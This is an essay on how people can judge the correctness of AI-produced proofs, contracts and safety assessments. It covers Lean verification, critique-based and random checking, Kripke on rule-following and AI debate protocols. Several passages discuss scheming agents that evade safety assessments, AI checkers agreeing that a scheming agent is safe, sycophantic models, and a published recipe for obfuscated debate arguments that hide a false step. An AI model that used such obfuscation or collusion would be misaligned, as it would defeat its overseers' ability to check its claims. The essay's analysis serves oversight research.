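Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced a proof he found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional proof. Reading them at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months. The nonprofit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof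 the day after the announcement.

### Whether the machine's verdict makes a proof correct

According to Lean's website, the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". This is slightly overstated, since Lean has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. One commenter on Fortnow's post had heard that such bugs matter only for proofs built to exploit them. Another replied that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might well build such a proof. That is a good reason to run several kernels, but not much of a reason to return to human referees, because they would have to read 17 million lines.

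Marro and colleagues argue that if an AI system writes a formal proof too long for people to inspect, people are back to trusting the system they wanted to evaluate. This seems wrong, because people have to trust the kernel instead, which is short enough for experts to read. The kernel is just as reliable when the proof is longer or its author is less honest.

For a formal proof, being correct is almost the same as passing the check. The proof is correct if every step follows by the rules, and the kernel is a program that applies those rules. An ideal run of the kernel would always show correctly whether the steps follow, but an actual run is only evidence, because the program may have bugs or the chip may be faulty.

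Whether a statement is true is a separate question from whether Lean can prove it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements about whole numbers neither provable nor refutable. One such statement may be that a certain equation has no whole-number solution. If "correct" meant "provable in Lean", neither "it has a solution" nor "it has none" would be a correct answer. A realist would say that one of them is correct and that Lean's axioms are too weak to show which.

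### Whether the formal statement is the one people meant

A proof assistant's kernel can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to judge whether that statement is the one people had in mind.

In the conference schedule example from Zhang and colleagues, a speaker named Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. An AI system could still prove in Lean that no speaker has overlapping sessions if it formally defined overlapping sessions as those that start at the same time. The theorem would be true and the proof valid, but Lee would still be scheduled for both sessions from 10:15 to 10:30.

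Other mistakes make a theorem empty. A theorem about every number that is both even and odd is true whatever it claims, because no such numbers exist. A conflict between two conditions may be much harder to see in a long formal statement. A commenter on Fortnow's post says that a mistake in ordinary programming may cause only a tolerable bug, but one contradictory definition in a formal proof can ruin everything built on it. Another commenter thinks a Lean proof is more likely to fail because the problem statement was coded wrongly than because Lean has a bug. According to NDTV, Anthropic's documentation for the VP ≠ VNP proof includes a similar warning that proving the statements in the formal files is different from showing that those statements capture everything the paper claims.

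One remedy is for people to write the statement and leave only the proof to the AI. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Claude worked for eleven days, and people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. A person can check that line, which uses only addition and powers, and ignore the other 13 million lines. Claude also wrote the intermediate statements, but a badly chosen one could not make the result wrong, because the kernel would still reject a final proof that didn't follow. Users in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive suggest publishing fixed challenge files that use only Lean's main mathematics library, which would make it easier to catch someone who has changed the theorem or added an axiom.

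People have more to check when the goal depends on specialized definitions, as VP ≠ VNP does. For software, Klaus and colleagues use tools that translate a program from Rust into Lean before anyone proves anything about it. The kernel checks the proof about the translation, so someone also has to trust that the translation behaves like the original.

Even when everybody accepts a formal statement of a problem, solving it may not tell people what they wanted to know. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow discusses the P versus NP problem, which is, roughly, whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. He notes that the answer to the official version could differ from the answer to the practical question. A proof that a "fast" method exists would settle the official version even if the method were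 too slow ever to use.

The permanent is a similar case. Anthropic proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n-by-n matrix grows at least as fast as 2 raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds every polynomial. But if the constant is 1 and the logarithm is in base 2, the bound for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix is only about 3 million operations, or about three times the number of entries in the matrix. The theorem answers Valiant's question, but it doesn't settle whether computing the permanent of a matrix that size is feasible.

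For a trillion-digit sum the gap hardly matters, because nobody disputes what the formal statement should be. But there is no agreed formal definition of a contract that "protects the client" or an agent that "is not scheming". A company could write a definition and prove that its agent satisfies it, but the whole dispute would then be about the definition.

### Proof as a social process

Long before machines could check such proofs, the logician J. Barkley Rosser asked anyone who offered a precise definition to replace his vague feeling for logical correctness, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis opened the 1977 version of their paper against formal proofs about programs with his question.

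The better-known version is from 1979, when De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification would never do for programs what proof does for mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, look for holes and use the result in their own work. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, quotes the paper's remark that "only a tiny fraction" of theorems come to be understood and believed by any sizable group of mathematicians. Nobody would want to read or retell thousands of lines of mechanical reasoning about a payroll program, so people could not come to believe it in the same way. De Millo and colleagues added that real programs keep changing and that their specifications are complicated. The paper drew hostility. In *A Polemical Overreach?*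 (2019), Lipton recalls that the charge in his title came up when an editor chose the paper for a collection of classics.

Later events count against the paper's claim about belief. In September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released three results related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. He held back a fourth because the Lean check had not finished. The check had become a condition for asking his colleagues to scrutinize the result, rather than a poor substitute for their scrutiny. But De Millo and colleagues were right about specifications. Experts still argue about definitions and whether a formal statement captures the problem, and this is a social process even if nobody reads the proof.

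The paper treats being understood and being believed as parts of one process, but with AI, people can now believe a proof without understanding it. In a dialogue on his blog, based on a real dinner conversation, Fortnow says he can't get excited about reading the new proofs. He isn't worried about whether the theorems are correct, since most have passed Lean. He says people read proofs mainly to learn techniques, and now they can ask an AI system to apply the techniques for them. He also reports guidelines from a group of theory faculty on hiring in the age of AI. They want departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, and to test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them, perhaps by asking for a blackboard talk. The faculty seem to think that a correct theorem with a candidate's name on it no longer shows that the candidate understands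 it.

### Correct until someone finds an error

Most answers don't come with a formal proof. For these, Marro and colleagues propose a standard they call critique-resilient correctness. They start from the post-comprehension regime, which they define as holding when any one of four conditions is met. Their procedure has a substitute for each.

| What people can no longer do reliably | What the procedure does instead |
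|---|---|
| Write questions hard enough for the best models | Models write the questions, and opponents can get faulty ones thrown out |
| Confirm a reference answer | There is no answer key, and an answer stands unless a critic refutes it |
| Judge a whole answer | People judge one alleged error at a time |
| Tell a hard question from an unclear one | The difficulty comes from how often models fail |

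A witness is something that proves an answer wrong and that a person can check by looking at only a small part of the answer. Examples are a counterexample to one step of a proof and an input that makes a program crash. A verifier with limited time and effort checks each proposed witness and upholds it, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. An answer is critique-resilient, relative to a set of critics, a verifier and a budget of time and effort, if the verifier upholds no witness that the critics produce against the answer or the question itself.

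Marro and colleagues tested this on mathematics with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote and answered one question in each of 44 areas. A second model could attack that answer or argue that the question made no sense, and the researchers dropped the question if the objection succeeded. Otherwise the second model gave its own answer, which the questioner could accept or challenge. After a short debate about the challenge, the remaining models voted on it, and people decided split votes.

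In one published example, an answer confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator, and the model that gave the answer admitted the mistake. Most of the judges upheld the complaint about the answer, but GPT-3.5 wrote that the complaint was valid and then voted for the model that had made the mistake.

Of the 1,897 exchanges that counted, the answerer won 1,226. The researchers scored these results with the formula that feedback training uses for human preferences, but they used it to compare the answering model's strength with the question's difficulty. The resulting ranking was close to the models' ranking on three human-written competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. The ranking barely changed when the researchers replaced the human adjudicators with a single model, even when that model was GPT-3.5.

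This is good evidence that the method can rank models, but much weaker evidence that the surviving answers were right, because nobody measured how many were wrong. In 1,201 of the 1,226 wins, the questioner accepted the answer. The "set of critics" for these answers was one model, sometimes GPT-3.5, so an answer could survive because its only critic was too weak to find its errors.

### What depends on the critics and the budget

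Marro and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is relative, since an answer that survives today's critics may not survive later ones. This is harmless if survival is only evidence of correctness, but it has strange results if survival is the definition. Every answer would then be correct if there were no critics or they had no time to work, and a company could make more of its model's answers correct by removing the best critic.

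The standard can also approve two answers that contradict each other. Suppose two proposed totals for the trillion-digit sum differ in one digit, so at most one is correct, and the critics can check only a million columns of each. For each total, they have about one chance in a million of checking the column where the two differ, so both will almost certainly pass.

In practice, Marro and colleagues don't treat the standard as a full definition either. If nobody produces a witness, they write, "we know only that the answer survived scrutiny, not that it is correct." This distinction makes sense only if correctness is more than surviving scrutiny. They also require a verifier who never upholds an invalid witness, which assumes there is a fact about each small claim. The theorems about debate also don't define correctness this way, since a debate can miss the full procedure's answer. Critique-resilient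 correctness has no full procedure to compare an answer against.

Critique resilience is a reasonable rule for deciding when to accept an answer. People have to stop checking at some point, and a rule that specifies the critics and how much checking they can do at least makes that point explicit. But an answer that passes can still be wrong, just as a patient can still be ill after a hospital stops running tests.

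The rule works best where wrong answers have short refutations. Marro and colleagues tentatively suggest that for an answer with n parts, the effort needed to confirm an error should grow no faster than log n. For a proof with a million steps, that would be on the order of 20 steps of work. Their exceptions include subjective questions and claims that something exists when nobody can produce an example.

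Contracts satisfy the condition only in part. Two conflicting clauses are an excellent witness, but a missing clause is a weaker one, because a critic has no passage to point to and may have to explain the whole deal to show that the contract needs the clause. The safety assessment satisfies the condition even less. The obvious witness against "this agent is not scheming" is the agent caught in the act, and a careful schemer won't provide that evidence. If the 3% estimate is too low because the assessors slightly overweighted each of 50 pieces of evidence, there may be no error in any single piece that a critic could prove.

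### Random checks with a known chance of success

Zhang and colleagues replace the critic with chance. Suppose the conference schedule has 20 requirements and violates exactly one of them. A check of one requirement chosen at random misses the problem 95% of the time. If the organizer keeps drawing at random from the full list, the chance that the schedule passes 59 checks in a row is

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

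or about 5%. The AI system's eloquence makes no difference, because it can't influence which requirement comes up.

The organizer could have checked all 20 requirements once and been certain. For a list of any length, reducing the chance of missing a single violation to 5% takes about three times as many random draws as there are requirements. Random checks save work only if a single mistake shows up in many of the possible checks.

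Multiplying matrices is a case where it does. Suppose an AI system multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, and reports the product C. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about two billion operations. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds described a cheaper test:

1. Choose a random list t of 1,000 zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by t, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t and compare the two results.

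This takes about six million operations. If C is right, the results always match. If C has a wrong entry, some element of t multiplies that entry, and switching the element between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two results. At most one of those values can therefore make the results match, so the test catches a wrong product at least half the time. A wrong product has at most one chance in 1,024 of passing ten tests with fresh lists. A single violation in the schedule, by contrast, shows up in only one check out of 20.

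A famous result from the early 1990s, the PCP theorem, extends this to formal proofs in general. Any such proof can be rewritten, at some cost in length, so that reading a few randomly chosen symbols exposes a false theorem at least half the time. (One commenter on Fortnow's post, who teaches the theorem, complains that Lean has made this use of it obsolete.)

Zhang and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the person who does the checking. Their procedure keeps a score that starts at 1. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a properly done check, and c the lowest chance that the person does the check properly. Each passed check multiplies the score by

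1 / (1 − c(1 − q))

and a single failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that they are willing to run. For a risk of 5%, the score has to reach 20. With the 20-requirement schedule and an organizer who never slips, that takes 59 passes. If the organizer does only 90% of the checks properly, it takes 66.

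Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever strategy the AI system uses. But the procedure may also reject true claims. They guarantee only that a true claim's chance of acceptance is at least the chance that every round goes well. Even if the AI system always responds adequately, 66 rounds that each have a 90% chance of going well give a minimum of about one in a thousand. The real chance would probably be higher, since not every slip makes a good schedule fail, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. In their example with 100 requirements, the organizer needs 332 passes but has time for 20.

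The 5% is the chance that a bad schedule passes, not the chance that an accepted schedule is bad. If an AI system produces only bad schedules, about one in 20 will pass, and every accepted schedule will be bad. Zhang and colleagues make this clear and treat the checks only as evidence with a known error rate.

That error rate holds only if the list of requirements is complete. If nobody wrote down that speakers need time to walk between buildings, no number of checks will catch the problem. This is another example of the gap between the formal statement and the intended one.

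Questioning an AI system can be nearly useless when the checks have no known chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model defended an answer and a weaker model questioned it freely. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the questioner accepted only 6% of deliberately wrong answers, or 9% when the defender was told that the questioner was a smaller model. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, with the same pair of models and no instruction to deceive, the questioner accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones.

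### Surviving all further scrutiny

Philosophers considered defining truth as what survives checking long before anyone proposed a limit on the amount of checking. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Charles Sanders Peirce proposed that the truth is the opinion on which everyone who investigates will ultimately agree. He knew that people lose evidence and forget things, but he thought it unphilosophical to suppose that a clear question would stay unanswered if investigation went far enough.

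Crispin Wright developed a related idea in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). He called a statement superassertible if people have, or could get, a justification for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and any improvement in their information. Unlike Peirce's definition, this doesn't require inquiry to have an end, which is an advantage because nobody could tell when they had reached it.

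Wright's standard requires an answer to survive more scrutiny than critique-resilient correctness does. Marro and colleagues ask whether any of these critics refutes the answer within this budget, while Wright asks whether it has a justification that no further investigation would overturn. On Wright's standard, a company can't improve its answers by removing a critic, because whatever that critic would have found still counts. The two totals for the trillion-digit sum can't both pass, because someone who kept checking columns would eventually reach the one where they differ. If a critic refutes an answer on Wednesday, the answer wasn't superassertible on Tuesday, even though everybody had good reason to accept it then.

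But nobody can complete the test, because however many critics have failed, the next one may succeed. A finite check is therefore only evidence that an answer is superassertible. A developer who adopts Wright's standard has the same problem as a realist, who must train a system on something that nobody can observe. A Lean proof comes closest to avoiding this problem, because more scrutiny of a valid formal proof will only confirm that the steps follow. But someone may still discover that the definition of "overlapping" was wrong.

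Wright didn't claim that truth is superassertibility in every subject. The idea suits questions about what is funny, because it is hard to believe that a joke could be funny if no one could ever tell. It might suit the question of whether a severance clause is fair, but it suits the safety assessment badly. Suppose a company concludes that an agent is harmless, runs it for a month without incident and then deletes it along with every record of its workings. If the agent was scheming and waiting for a better opportunity, the company's conclusion would be false, yet it could survive all later scrutiny because nothing would be left to examine.

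## Whether a community can set the standard for answers none of its members can check

On Kripke's account, a community holds its members to a standard by noticing when their answers deviate. A pupil who answers 5 to 68 + 57 gets corrected, and a grocer who counts strangely loses customers. It is less clear how much of the account still applies when an answer is too long or strange for anyone to notice that it deviates.

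Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, summarize Kripke's solution as saying that a way of continuing a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. Their summary goes further than Kripke, who says only when people may call an answer right. Taken literally, it would also, awkwardly, count an answer as correct when it survived only because nobody could check it.

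### A sum too long for anyone to add

Suppose a machine adds two trillion-digit numbers and prints every carry along with the answer. To check one column, a person adds the two digits and the carry from the right. If the digits are 7 and 5 and the carry is 1, the machine should have printed 3 and carried 1. Nobody could check all trillion columns alone, but a million people could take a million columns each. At one column a second, eight hours a day, they would finish in about five weeks.

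A community can sometimes check an answer that none of its members can check alone, but it needs rules for handling mistakes. If its members divide up a sum with a trillion columns and each person makes one mistake in every thousand, the first pass will contain a billion mistakes, and nobody would call the total right or wrong based on that pass alone.

Now suppose a machine adds two numbers with 10^30 digits each. Eight billion people, each checking one column a second without sleep, would need about four trillion years to check the sum, so the community will never have an answer of its own. In one column that nobody ever looks at, the digits are 3 and 4 with no carry, and the machine prints 8. The machine's answer still seems wrong, but on Kripke's account people may call an answer wrong when it differs from the one they are inclined to give, and here they aren't inclined to give any.

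Members of a community who can't check a very long sum can still make a weaker claim, that the answer is wrong if any column is wrong. They agree about how to add long numbers, and anyone who saw a column with a wrong digit would object to it. This partly answers the complaint that a community's dispositions are finite, because people are disposed to judge any one of the columns correctly even though they could never get through all of them.

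The sceptic can still question what people mean by "any". People have only used the word for collections they could survey or reason about, so perhaps they have always meant "any, up to some enormous number". If the numbers had more digits than there are particles in the universe, nobody could write them out for others to inspect.

A realist will say that the community only has to use "+" for addition, and arithmetic then determines the answer. But agreement on smaller sums can't settle the sceptic's question of what makes "+" stand for addition. If the huge sum has a correct answer, then meaning addition must involve more than agreeing with other people.

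### Why a machine cannot fix the rule

People can't supply the missing standard by defining the sum as whatever the machine prints. Kripke objects to this definition on pages 32 to 37 of his book, and he developed his objections in a 1984 lecture, where he was speaking for himself and not for Wittgenstein. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) describes the lecture from a transcript.

One difficulty is that machines have limited memory. Kripke explained in the lecture that this matters less for adding than for multiplying. A machine that adds from right to left only has to remember whether it is carrying a 1, so a tiny device could add numbers of any length if somebody kept feeding it columns. No fixed amount of memory is enough to multiply numbers of every length.

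Every real machine eventually breaks down. Burgess gives the example of "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if they are below some limit, larger than the number of particles in the universe, and zero otherwise. A machine that multiplies correctly until it breaks down has also nultiplied correctly, so nothing in its output shows which it was doing.

Kripke argues that nobody can tell from a machine's physical properties alone which of its outputs are mistakes. This is his answer to the natural reply that the machine would have gone on giving products if it had never broken down, and Burgess considers it the most important point in the discussion. Suppose a gear sticks and an adding machine prints 8 for 3 and 4. The stuck gear is a malfunction if the machine is supposed to add, but not if it is supposed to compute a function that gives 8 for those numbers. In that case,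 a gear that turned freely would have been the malfunction. The gear's physical description is the same in both cases. People seldom notice the problem because they know that somebody built the machine to add, which they would not know about a machine that had fallen from the sky.

Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, defends this argument, and several programmers replied under the post that one can inspect the circuits. Inspection shows what the machine will do with numbers it has never been given, which a list of past answers can't, but it doesn't show which outputs are errors. For example, a chip that stores whole numbers in 32 bits can count up to 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 then gives 0. The wiring fully explains the 0, but whether it is a mistake depends on whether somebody wanted ordinary addition or arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

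Some philosophers resist Kripke's conclusion. Stabler (1987) argued in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the standard account of what it is for a machine to compute a function can avoid the objection without circularity. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* argues that malfunctions are part of reality, not just of people's concepts. But it also holds that an artefact must have an intended function, so even on this view the makers' intentions matter.

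If the makers' intentions decide what counts as a malfunction, we can't use the machine to explain what the makers meant by "add". It may also be unclear whose intentions count. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, Buechner (2018) asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate what it computes, and what competence that user needs. Buechner compares this to the question of who sets the conventions for words, and leaves both open.

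The problem is more practical for AI models, because developers train them on examples instead of writing out the rule. Barman and colleagues report that models trained on sums up to a certain length were nearly perfect within that length, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Many of the six earlier remedies they examined extended the range, but none removed the collapse. Whether these models count as failing depends on whether they are meant to add sums of any length or only sums of the length they were trained on. The researchers knew they wanted addition in general, and they could see the failures because the correct sums were easy to compute. A model that assesses AI agents for scheming might fail in the same way on unfamiliar agents, and researchers would have no correct assessments to compare with its own.

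### Deferring to instruments and experts

Most people can't distinguish gold from a good imitation, but they can still use the word "gold" because they rely on others who can tell the difference. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor. Communities also defer to instruments. A shopkeeper whose total differs from the cash register's will usually correct her own, and she will accept the register's total when a sum is too long to do by hand.

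Kripke's account extends naturally to answers from machines. People may assert an answer if a machine they have reason to trust gives it, just as they may say a ring is gold if a jeweler has tested it. But they can also withdraw their trust. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium chip gave wrong results for some divisions. Those results had been wrong all along, though people had been entitled to accept them, and nobody concluded that the results had been right until he found the flaw.

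Putnam imagined a piece of metal that Archimedes could not have told apart from gold, but that a modern chemist could. He held that it wasn't gold in Archimedes' time either, because the word applied to whatever had the same underlying nature as the samples people called gold. On his view, then, experts don't decide what is gold, even collectively. Someone who uses Putnam's idea to rescue the communal view may end up with a realist standard.

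Deference works fairly well for the contract. Clients rely on lawyers, lawyers try to predict how courts will rule, and a court has the authority to settle a dispute. Lawyers could also rely on an AI system that had predicted many rulings accurately. But courts rule on the clauses that people fight over, and most clauses never reach court. The claim that a 5,000-clause contract protects the client therefore rests mostly on predictions of rulings that nobody will request.

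Deference is much harder to justify for the safety assessment. People came to trust calculators because they could check small sums. They can check a test for scheming only on agents already caught scheming or deliberately trained to scheme, and the test may be detecting whatever made those agents easy to recognize. One could follow Putnam and say that a new agent is scheming if its internal processes are relevantly like those of known schemers. That would be a standard, but no expert can yet apply it reliably, and whether an agent met it would not depend on what experts said.

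### AI checkers as members of the community

A community could admit AI systems as members rather than treat them as instruments. An AI checker might then object to a deviant answer that no human can notice. Kripke's account does not obviously rule out such members. A pupil joins the community of adders by giving the expected answers and accepting correction, and a machine might do both.

*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) makes a case for communities made up entirely of machines. It argues that two AI agents whose signals people can't read are not using a private language in Wittgenstein's sense, because each agent has a partner, and a misunderstanding lowers their reward. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports that agents developed signals with regular uses and public criteria of correctness. It takes this to satisfy the criteria for a language game,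 Wittgenstein's term for an activity in which words have a use, but leaves open whether the agents follow a rule or merely behave in accordance with one.

The reward matters more here than the partner. Suppose two AI systems earn a point whenever they give the same answer to a long sum. They can earn every point by always printing 0. To train them to add, someone has to reward them for correctly answering sums whose answers are known, or for succeeding at a task that fails if the sum is wrong. The standard then comes from the task and whoever chose it, not just from the systems' agreement.

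Adults also choose what to teach children. But a child who has learned to add can later correct the teacher, and can keep objecting however confident the teacher is. AI checkers may not do this. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes models that give in when a user insists, and notes that this often looks like agreement or helpfulness. Crusoe would gain little from a companion who agreed with whatever he felt sure of. The same paper warns that a person and a model can mean different things by "fairness". The same could well be true of "scheming".

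If developers retrain every checker whose verdict they dislike, the checkers' objections carry little weight. But if developers stop correcting them, the checkers, which could share many mistakes, may all start to go wrong without anyone noticing. A court could still overrule them on a contract. In the safety assessment, however, the checkers would be judging systems much like themselves. If both they and a new agent were scheming, the checkers could all agree that the agent was safe, and their agreement would make the false verdict look better supported.

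Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that language models can join the community merely by becoming more capable. Fenoglio draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge. Fenoglio argues that language models, unlike people, don't have to answer for what they assert. Humans alone therefore enforce correctness and bear responsibility, and an output has standing only if people take it up. Conventions that AI systems settle on among themselves count as norms only through human oversight at some stage. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems the standing they now lack.

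This is persuasive about responsibility. If a company relies on an AI-written contract and the contract fails, somebody at the company is responsible. But enforcing a standard is different from making an answer meet it. Fenoglio describes a novice programmer who accepts AI-written code that looks right but fails under inspection. The code was already faulty when the novice accepted it. Fenoglio can say that the novice is subject to the standards of more experienced programmers, but this doesn't help when no programmer can check the code, because nobody is then enforcing the standard and the code may still be faulty.

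### Accepting that there is no correct answer

A defender of the communal view could also accept that some of these questions have no correct answer. In his lectures on the foundations of mathematics, Wittgenstein imagined a rule that specifies what to do at every step below 100 and allows anything from there on. He said this would be a different mathematics. A community could adopt such a rule, but people don't treat addition that way. If two computers give different totals for a long sum, engineers look for a fault in one of them.

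Denying that the trillion-digit sum has a correct answer would be particularly odd, since a million people could check it in five weeks. Denying that the 10^30-digit sum has one would have little practical effect, but it would mean that a sum with no correct answer today could acquire one if there were more people to check it, or if they lived longer.

The proposal is more plausible for ethical rules. Seo and Thorson's *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* retells a story by the playwright Jean Kerr. Before a dinner party, she gave her sons a list of things not to do, such as using the guest towels. They ate the daisies on the dining table, which she hadn't thought to forbid. Whether they disobeyed her depends on what one takes the point of her rules to be. Seo and Thorson argue that a language community has to judge whether someone is following a rule, but that for ethical rules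 there may be no wide agreement on which community to ask. Choosing one requires more rules, which require still more.

That last step proves too much, since it would also apply to addition. McDowell's example of a walker who follows a signpost without interpreting it suggests that training can end the regress. But Seo and Thorson are right that ethical rules often lack an agreed community. A contract that requires "reasonable notice" may have no single correct reading if people in the trade disagree about what is reasonable, at least until a court chooses one.

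This is much harder to believe about scheming, because an agent with a hidden objective may act on it next month whether or not its assessors could have known about it. A company that could declare the question unanswerable would also have an excuse for releasing the agent.

### Agreement on how to check

People can agree on how to check an answer without agreeing on the answer, or even having one. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) points to passages in the *Philosophical Investigations* where the agreement that matters includes how people act, judge and correct one another, as well as how they define words. Kripke uses a similar idea to allow for slips in addition. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks that wrong answers seem to agree with other people's "in procedure".

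Agreement on a method and agreement on its results aren't completely separate. Wittgenstein remarks that what people call measuring depends partly on their getting fairly constant results. If a million people recited the same rules for adding a column and then gave a million different answers, they would not share a method of adding. They have to agree on the answers to at least some small sums before they can be said to agree on how to check a large one.

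The long sum meets this condition, since people agree on what to do with each column and nearly always get the same result. The correct total is then the one they would reach by applying the method properly to every column. But "properly" raises the same difficulty as the machine's stuck gear. A person's answer for a column counts as a mistake only if the method requires a different answer, even for columns nobody will ever see. Agreement on the method therefore settles the total only if the method determines results beyond those people have agreed on, and Kripke's account does not explain how it could.

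People agree more on who should decide a dispute over a contract clause than on what the decision should be. That is enough to settle a dispute that reaches court, because a judge has the authority to rule. Experts who assess AI agents have no equivalent of a court. They also don't yet agree on which tests would expose an agent that schemes carefully, so they lack a shared method as well as a shared answer.

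A community could try to develop such a standard. Some philosophers have concluded from Wittgenstein that instructions never fully determine how to apply them, and that people apply them in the same way because of shared training and habits. An AI system told to reduce the number of people with cancer could poison the water supply, because killing people would also reduce that number. On this approach, developers should train the system to follow instructions as people would, and should judge it by its performance, not its inner states. This is good advice for instructions that can be interpreted too narrowly. But a scheming agent could pass many performance tests while waiting for a chance to act on its own aims, much as Kripke's function quus gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57.

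## Whether a short debate reaches the answer the full procedure would give

For the contract, the full procedure requires people to answer 12,502,500 questions, which is too many to be practical. A debate is supposed to reach the same answer with very few. Even someone who thinks the full procedure defines the correct answer needs a reason to believe that the debate will reach it. Researchers have looked for one in complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. In their theorems, they mostly take the human-judgment oracle's verdicts as given and study whether a debate reaches the answer those verdicts imply.

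### Debaters with unlimited computing power

For their 2018 theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer only questions that can be solved within that limit. If an AI system proposes a solution x, such as a timetable, H only has to check it, which is often much easier than finding one. If a second system can reply with an objection y, H can help decide whether there is an x that survives every possible y. With a third round, the question becomes whether there is a claim such that every objection has a reply, and each further round adds another layer.

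If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Nobody could search all the possible games, but two perfect players could settle the question by playing a single game, and a novice could count the score.

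Under the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a fast judge that will get the right answer if both debaters play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power. If the first player has a forced win that neither debater can find, a single game shows only who played better. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that even a superhuman AI system could solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems, and think its advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world.

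### Obfuscated arguments

Limited computing power often holds back an honest debater more than a dishonest one, which makes it a more serious problem. Barnes and Christiano reported this in *Debate update* in 2020. They found that a dishonest debater can make an "obfuscated argument", which both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge, is prime. It is actually the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. A quick test shows that a number like this isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong. She argues that the number has no factor in the lower half of the range where its smaller factor could be, and none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but Bob would have to find the factor to know which. He guesses, and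 Alice splits the half he picks in the same way. It takes about a thousand splits to get down to a single candidate, and Bob has to guess right every time. (When Alice and Bob argued about how many primes there are below a million, Bob could point to the wrong half because he could count the primes in it.)

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would make debate fail, because Bob might convince the judge that factors are very hard to find, so that his failure to find one means little. They were more worried by debates people held about physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, someone defending the wrong answer could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and these arguments did not look obviously different from honest ones.

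They also gave a recipe for hiding a false step in an argument. Alice picks a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if her conclusion is false. She then argues that the claim is true and that it implies her conclusion. If her conclusion is false, the first half of this argument fails when the claim is false, and the second half fails when it is true. She defends each half in the same way, so the number of statements doubles each round. In a version that uses only formal logic, exactly one of the statements is false at each stage. After 20 rounds there are about a million statements, and neither debater knows which one is false.

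An honest Bob can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments can also be long. One of the two that Barnes and Christiano partly mapped out had about 30 steps with less than half of it filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

This evidence comes from a small number of debates. A commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. But the method doesn't depend on anything special about physics, so it is reasonable to expect the same problem in other subjects. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate about a large argument in two cases: when the argument is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or when it is robust enough that only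 many flaws could make its conclusion wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater's work is roughly proportional to the length of the argument, and the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If human verdicts never vary, the judge needs the same number of them however long the argument is. Alice's trick with RSA-2048 no longer works, because she would have to list about 10^308 possible factors.

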